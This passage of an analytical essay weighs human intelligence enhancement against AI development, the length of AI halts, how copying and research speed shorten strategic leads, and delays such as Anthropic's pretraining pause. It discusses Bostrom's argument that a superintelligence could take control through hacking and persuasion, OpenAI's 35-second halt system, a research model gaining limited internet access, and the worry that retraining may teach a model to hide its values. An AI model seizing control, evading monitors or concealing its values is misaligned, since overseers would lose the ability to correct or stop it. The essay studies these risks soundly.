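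The fifth premise has no direct evidence, because the enhanced people it describes have never existed. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. A high IQ also doesn't guarantee good judgement about one's own ideas. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom and sanity to be harder to raise than IQ, and hopes that some enhanced people will happen to have them too.

That hope depends on how many enhanced people would end up working on alignment. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about three would have an IQ above 160. If enhancement raised the average by 30 points and left the spread unchanged, about 2,300 would. If one in ten of those also had exceptional judgement, and one in ten of that group chose to work on alignment, the result would be about 23 people.

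### How long the halt would have to last, and who would keep it

Yudkowsky and Soares speak of holding back superintelligence for "multiple decades" and say the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work. A critic who commented on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* points out that an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Adding Millidge's 15 to 30 years for the technology and an assumed 5 to 20 years for the research gives a total of 40 to 75 years. A halt that began in 2027 would end between 2067 and 2102. A pause of a few weeks or months at one company would make no difference to this plan.

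Benson-Tilsen compares a pause with no exit to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. If enhancement is the only way out, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

A halt on AI development would become harder to enforce over time. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can't, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI, or somebody would get round the ban. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. Even if a halt slowed this to a 10 percent gain each year, after 50 years a developer could train the same model with less than a hundredth of the computing power. Inspectors would then have to watch many small data centres rather than a few giant ones.

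Nearly every government would have to take part in a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, calls for strict monitoring and enforcement, because one reckless country could build the system the others had given up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's proposal, would forbid superintelligence until somebody can build it safely.

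The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites nuclear agreements as precedents, but they are only partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. If an AI treaty took as long, it would arrive in the mid-2030s, which is too late on the faster forecasts. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, which shows that an agreement can last, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons in that time. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive one secret superintelligence.

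### Whether cleverer people would reduce the danger

Enhanced people might also choose to build AI. Benson-Tilsen takes this possibility seriously and sets out the case against enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Extra intelligence would help most with work that is held back by a lack of difficult ideas, such as basic AI research. Regulation is slowed more by long negotiations and the time people need to understand a danger, and a few brilliant adults can't do much about either. Basic research is also the hardest kind to police, since it doesn't need a huge data centre. And AI companies would have plenty of money to recruit enhanced people.

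Benson-Tilsen still expects the balance to be favourable. One reason, given in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is a "reversal test". If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be an odd coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest.

The weak step is the "if not", because a slightly duller species might have taken centuries longer to invent computers and would be in no danger from AI yet. A better argument is that doing harm usually takes less understanding than helping. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. If safe AI is much harder to make than dangerous AI, extra intelligence should be more help to those making safe AI. That would do little good if dangerous AI came first, so the proposal depends heavily on the halt.

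### Millidge's case that AI is easier to align

Millidge thinks enhanced humans would be more dangerous than AI, the opposite of what the plan assumes. A society that created millions of enhanced people would soon depend on them for its science and economy, so it would have to trust their values. People have selfish drives and can deceive one another, and power tends to corrupt them. Millidge argues that we have far better tools for making AI safe than for doing the same with humans.

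| Task | With an AI | With an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its thoughts | Developers can record its reasoning and internal signals without its noticing | Brain scans are crude, and the person knows about them |
| Controlling what it learns | Developers choose the training data | Children find things out for themselves and may reject what adults teach |
| Undoing a mistake | Developers can pause it and restore an earlier version | Impossible |
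| Correcting its values | Developers can retrain it or edit its weights | Rewards and punishments work only roughly |
| Covering every case | One set of weights serves for all copies | Every child is different |
| Learning from trials | Many trials, with quick results | About 20 years per trial |

Discovering a problem in enhanced humans would also leave people with terrible choices, because nobody could decently kill a person the way a company can delete a faulty model. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of the enhanced humans turned out to be brilliant sociopaths planning to seize power.

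Better neuroscience might close some of these gaps. But Millidge points out that scientists who understood the brain well enough to read and correct its values could probably use the same knowledge to build a digital mind. Enhanced humans would then lose their head start. The only advantage Millidge grants them is their late arrival, which would leave decades to prepare and another 10 to 20 years of warning after the first are born.

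The table compares the tools fairly, but more tools don't guarantee a safer result. Millidge acknowledges that a developer who keeps retraining a model until the warning signs disappear may have fixed its values or may have taught it to hide them. Copies of a model also share any mistake in its weights, whereas variety among people gives some protection. One reader of kh's reply to Millidge, discussed below, would accept 1 percent of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the other 99 percent could deal with them.

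Millidge's strongest claim is that if people can't align AI even with all these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. This would follow if both started equally far from good values. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans start closer, and call them "pre-aligned". Parents can't read a child's mind or return the child to an earlier state, yet very few children grow up to be murderers.

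Millidge answers that the values people admire come mostly from culture, not biology, and that language models learn them very well from text. This is true of knowing the values, but a model could know them without acting on them, just as a clever psychopath could get full marks in an ethics exam.

The two sides also imagine different kinds of enhanced humans. Millidge imagines millions of people running the economy, with IQs that might reach 300. Yudkowsky and Soares want a group only modestly smarter than the best scientists so far, enhanced slowly and working in a carefully designed institution. People's values seem much less likely to change with that smaller increase in intelligence.

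### kh's reply

The forum author kh, who would delay AI smarter than humans for at least a century and improve people instead, replied to Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. The reply lists only the advantages of this approach and does not weigh them against those of AI.

Its central argument is that if a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made, and people now have fairly good values, then slightly altered people who grow up in a slightly altered society should have fairly good values too. An AI differs from people in both construction and upbringing. The argument is sensible for small changes but weakens as they accumulate. People's values have changed a lot over the centuries even without genetic change, which Millidge uses as evidence that they may not remain stable.

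kh's other main argument is about pace. Enhancement would take decades, so people could think about each step, and governments working at human speed could pass laws in time. Biology would also limit how far it could go at first, since brains can't grow much larger and the human population contains only so many helpful gene variants. Here the failure of the parity claim counts in humans' favour. If people could improve themselves as quickly as machines might, kh's institutions would have no more time to adapt than they have with AI.

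Ordinary people might also keep a place in a world with enhanced humans. An enhanced person needs food, air and two decades of upbringing, so they couldn't undercut other people's wages the way cheap copies of an AI could. Laws that protected the enhanced from fraud or pollution would mostly protect their neighbours too. Power would be less concentrated, because enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, while one company might own the best AI. This last point applies more to widely available enhancement than to a small chosen team, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people could reasonably fear a power grab by such a team.

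One commenter asked whether humanity would split into a clever caste and everyone else. Benson-Tilsen replied that a continuous range is more likely, because the technology would spread gradually and parents would want different things from it. The genetic effects that can be used today account for only about 20 percent of the differences in IQ, which is too little to separate people clearly into two groups. Benson-Tilsen also guesses that strong enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo. If the price stayed closer to Millidge's figure of $100,000, a divide would be much harder to avoid.

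Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good future. kh says it would be very bad for enhanced humans to kill everyone else, but "it would still be a human future". That would do little to reassure someone who mainly cares about the people alive now.

### Enhancement for its own sake

Several of these writers would want enhancement even if it had no effect on AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks more capable people would be better able to care for themselves and their families and to invent things that help others. Yudkowsky and Soares consider modest enhancement worthwhile "on its own terms". Disease prevention, which far more parents want, uses almost the same laboratory methods as raising intelligence. Despite the warnings, Millidge expects biology to be the next route to greater intelligence if AI stalls or governments hold it back.

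On this view the timetable matters much less. A safe way to spare children from Alzheimer's disease would be welcome in 2060 even if machines did most of the world's research by then. A higher IQ might be worth less in the job market, but a person could still enjoy understanding more.

But without the emergency, enhancement has to meet ordinary medical standards. A parent who wants a healthy, clever child can wait for the trials, and has no reason to accept an untested set of 300 edits in the hope of saving the world.

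## How copying and speed shorten leads and response times

A safe treatment for embryos will still be useful if it arrives ten years late, but an attempt to influence AI might not be. A strategic window is the period in which an action can still change the outcome. For example, a government can regulate a technology fairly easily while only three companies have it, but not once anyone can download it. People usually describe these windows in months, but technical progress often closes them, so faster research closes them sooner.

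### Converting calendar time into research time

If research runs *k* times as fast as before, *t* months bring as much progress as *k* × *t* months did before. At ten times the old pace, a company that stays six months ahead of its rival is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. For comparison, in December 2021, five years before December 2026, ChatGPT was still almost a year from release.

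What happens to a lead depends on who speeds up. Suppose company A starts six months ahead of company B.

| Who works ten times as fast | What happens to A's lead |
|---|---|
| Only A | After six months, it has grown to five years of progress at the old pace |
| Both | The technical gap stays the same, but B can now cross it in 18 days |
| Only B | B catches up in about 20 days |

The second row matters most to a company that hopes to use its lead for safety work. At the old pace, A could stop for six months before B caught up, but at ten times that pace it could stop for only 18 days.

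Safety research could speed up too, so six months' worth of it might get done in those 18 days. That depends on how much of the work AI can do, and models are still weak at picking promising safety projects.

A tenfold speedup is also far above anything measured so far. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was a 1.9-fold speedup. At that rate, six months would yield the progress that previously took about eleven.

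### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead that it could take complete control of the world. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The leader in a technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.
2. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts.
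3. A superintelligent system could then use strategy, persuasion, hacking and new inventions faster than others could respond.
4. So the first project could gain a decisive advantage and use it to stop its rivals from catching up.

If the same rise in capability took decades, several projects would probably complete it at around the same time. If it took months or years, Bostrom thinks one project might finish ahead of the others or several might finish together. The earlier accelerating example falls in this middle range, because its ten doublings of software efficiency take nearly six years.

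The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. This is a partial test of whether a country with a large lead will use it to take control. Bostrom replies that human leaders have scruples and doubts and need their organisations' support, while a machine might have none of these restraints. His answer is fair for a machine acting for itself but less convincing for a company or government that owns one.

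Another objection is that being years ahead in software doesn't supply an army or a power station. The leading project would still buy its chips and electricity from other people, who could refuse to sell. Rivals who saw the danger coming might also sabotage the project or threaten war while they still could. These objections lose force if the leader can hide its progress, or if its system is good enough at hacking and persuasion to get physical resources from others. (Hanson's doubt that one project could outgrow the rest of the world applies here too.)

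### What a copied model gives away

A lead in AI is also unusually easy to lose. Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model has learned, whereas an engineer who moves to a rival takes only one person's knowledge. Soviet spies obtained the design of the first American atomic bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers needed four more years to build and test a bomb. A stolen model would work as soon as the thief had suitable chips and the program to run it.

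Publishing the weights legally gives everybody the same skill, and the developer can't recall the copies. A rival without the weights can still get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspects that American companies have made distillation harder and that Chinese developers are starting to fall behind as a result.

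However, stealing a model doesn't give the thief more chips, or the staff and methods behind the next model. Suppose the leader works at ten times the old pace because of the AI researchers it runs, and the thief has a tenth as many chips. If λ, the exponent in the parallel penalty, is 0.5, the thief works at about 3.2 times the old pace. After six months the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace and the thief 1.6 years, so the leader is 3.4 years ahead again. A thief with as many chips as the leader could keep up.

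Leads are already short. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Without secrecy and limits on chips, these leads would probably be even shorter.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in cybersecurity, in which advanced AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. They can use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before equally capable ones become widely available. Copying could end that advantage, because every attacker can get such a model on the day somebody publishes it. A repair is also easy to copy, but the owner of each computer still has to install it.

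### Thirty-five seconds and eighteen months

Copying can also help people respond quickly. An operator that finds a fault can correct one set of weights and load it everywhere, whereas a hospital that finds a gap in its doctors' training has to retrain them one by one.

Stopping a model can be faster still. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails.

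Thirty-five seconds is very quick for a human organisation, but 154,000 instances each writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 270 million tokens in that time. If eight hours of human thought is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, that is more than 1,100 working days. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or monitoring program decides to act, and OpenAI has no such switch for copies on other people's computers.

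Governments move much more slowly than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to the hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The draft SAFE AI Act is one of three proposals before the US Congress that would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it among the strongest so far. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start after Congress passed it, which is about 1.4 million times as long as OpenAI's halt.

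The comparison is slightly unfair, since OpenAI is stopping its own computers, while a new regulator has to hire staff, write rules that hold up in court and learn to test models it didn't build. But if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in the 18 months before the rules take effect. If research moved at ten times today's pace, those 18 months would bring 15 years' worth of progress at the current rate.

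Part of the delay is procedural. American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives this as an example of a schedule that doesn't change with urgency. Governments can sometimes move faster. In early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force gave AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though ordering a company to hire somebody is much easier than building a regulator.

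### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this mismatch to get much worse, because they think advanced AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument is:

1. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.
2. The total amount of mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.
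3. This will probably still be true when AI matches people in ability.
4. So when AI's total catches up with the human one, the growth of the combined total will jump.
5. That will be enough to make technology advance about ten times as fast.

A made-up example shows why the change could seem sudden. Suppose people do 99 units of research a year and AI does one, and that the human part grows by 4 percent a year while the AI part grows tenfold each year. The total rises from 100 to 113 in the first year, which would be easy to overlook, and then to 207, 1,111 and about 10,100 in the next three years.

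The last step is the least certain. With a λ of 0.5, making progress ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much research, an amount the example reaches in the fourth year. With a λ of 0.2, it takes 100,000 times as much. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At tenfold growth a year, though, the pessimistic λ adds only three years, so the argument depends more on whether that growth continues than on λ.

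MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such a decade might be like. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

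Nobody would notice if everything sped up equally, but people don't think or negotiate faster when their technology improves. In another version of the thought experiment, the century still lasts a hundred years, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The most obvious objection is that some physical work can't be sped up. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work behind a century of progress can't go any faster, that progress would still take at least ten years, even if thinking were instant. If a fifth can't, it would take at least 20. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, because they need slow or expensive experiments. They also expect industry to expand explosively, which would give researchers more laboratories and machines. Researchers could then run more experiments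 at once, though this wouldn't shorten a ten-year trial.

A separate objection is that AI will be adopted slowly. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues against this view, quotes one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. A program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures make people cautious, and regulators add further checks, so new tools spread slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

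This seems right about hospitals, and it's a good reason to doubt that cures would reach patients ten times as fast. It's a much weaker reason to expect AI research to slow down, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. Criminals who use AI to break into computers don't wait for approval either. Slow adoption could therefore delay many of the benefits without giving people much more time to deal with the dangers.

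Some preparations can't be left to a later AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, for example, that an agreement to share power after AI surpasses people may be possible only before anyone has that power.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay buys

A developer can try to gain more time to respond by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

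Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low mainly because it assumes that other research continues during the six-week delay. Anthropic's staff and their AI assistants can keep improving algorithms, then use the improvements when training begins. Efficiency usually triples each year, so a run that starts six weeks late gets about 14 percent more out of the same chips. The delay also matters little unless the late model is important to the research that follows.

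One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether there was any real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished a pretraining run and needed the chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. People outside the company don't have enough evidence to tell whether the delay was real.

Anthropic's other measure, a waiting period, may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Waiting takes away some of the advantage of copying, because the developer can't immediately run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers.

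Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
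| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days later |

*Lifland's figures are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect builds up because each late model also delays its successors, but it does so slowly because researchers can use the previous, only slightly worse model while they wait. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and the resulting figures are medians with a wide spread. The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence because both rely on the same group's modelling.

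In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would gain about four months. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

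A short lead limits how long one company or country can slow down alone. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of China, it can't slow down for several years and stay in front. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the same short lead is a reason for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research at the slowest speed that kept its lead.

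The AI Futures Project hopes such an agreement could delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would be much longer than any company has offered, but still too short for the multi-decade plans to enhance humans. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

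### Why chips could hold a window open

Such a tool is most promising for chips, because nobody can copy a chip like a file. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a few factories can use those machines. Large data centres also need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A government might therefore be able to count most of the chips that could run a file, even if it can't find every copy of the file.

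Amodei wants to keep the American export controls that limit China's supply of computing power. Lifland prefers to go further and cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks a cap would work better than Amodei's proposal to block models that become more capable without becoming safer. That proposal requires officials to judge how dangerous each model is.

A cap on chips would slow progress more as AI took over more of the research, because the copies that make machine research so fast need chips to run. Under the earlier formula for labour and research computing, if people do all the labour, cutting the chips to a tenth affects only experiments, and progress falls to about 35 percent of its former rate. If AI does all the labour on the same chips, the cut also removes nine-tenths of the researchers, and progress falls to 10 percent.

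The cap would be difficult to enforce because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. A company with a system like OpenAI's could track much of this work, but inspectors would have to trust its records or find a way to check them. To make waiting periods easier to check, annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights and use that version only for safety tests until the wait is over. The auditor could tell from the fingerprint whether a particular file had completed its wait, but not whether the developer was secretly running a different one.

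Better algorithms would weaken a cap, as they would a long halt. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, they would make up for a tenfold cut in chips in just over two years. But if AI does all the research, the cut also slows the search for better algorithms. Getting back to the original pace would then take about eight years, assuming that each gain in efficiency speeds up research as much as an equal gain in chips. This estimate would not hold if some developers were outside the agreement, because they could keep improving their algorithms at full speed, and those algorithms are as easy to copy as weights.
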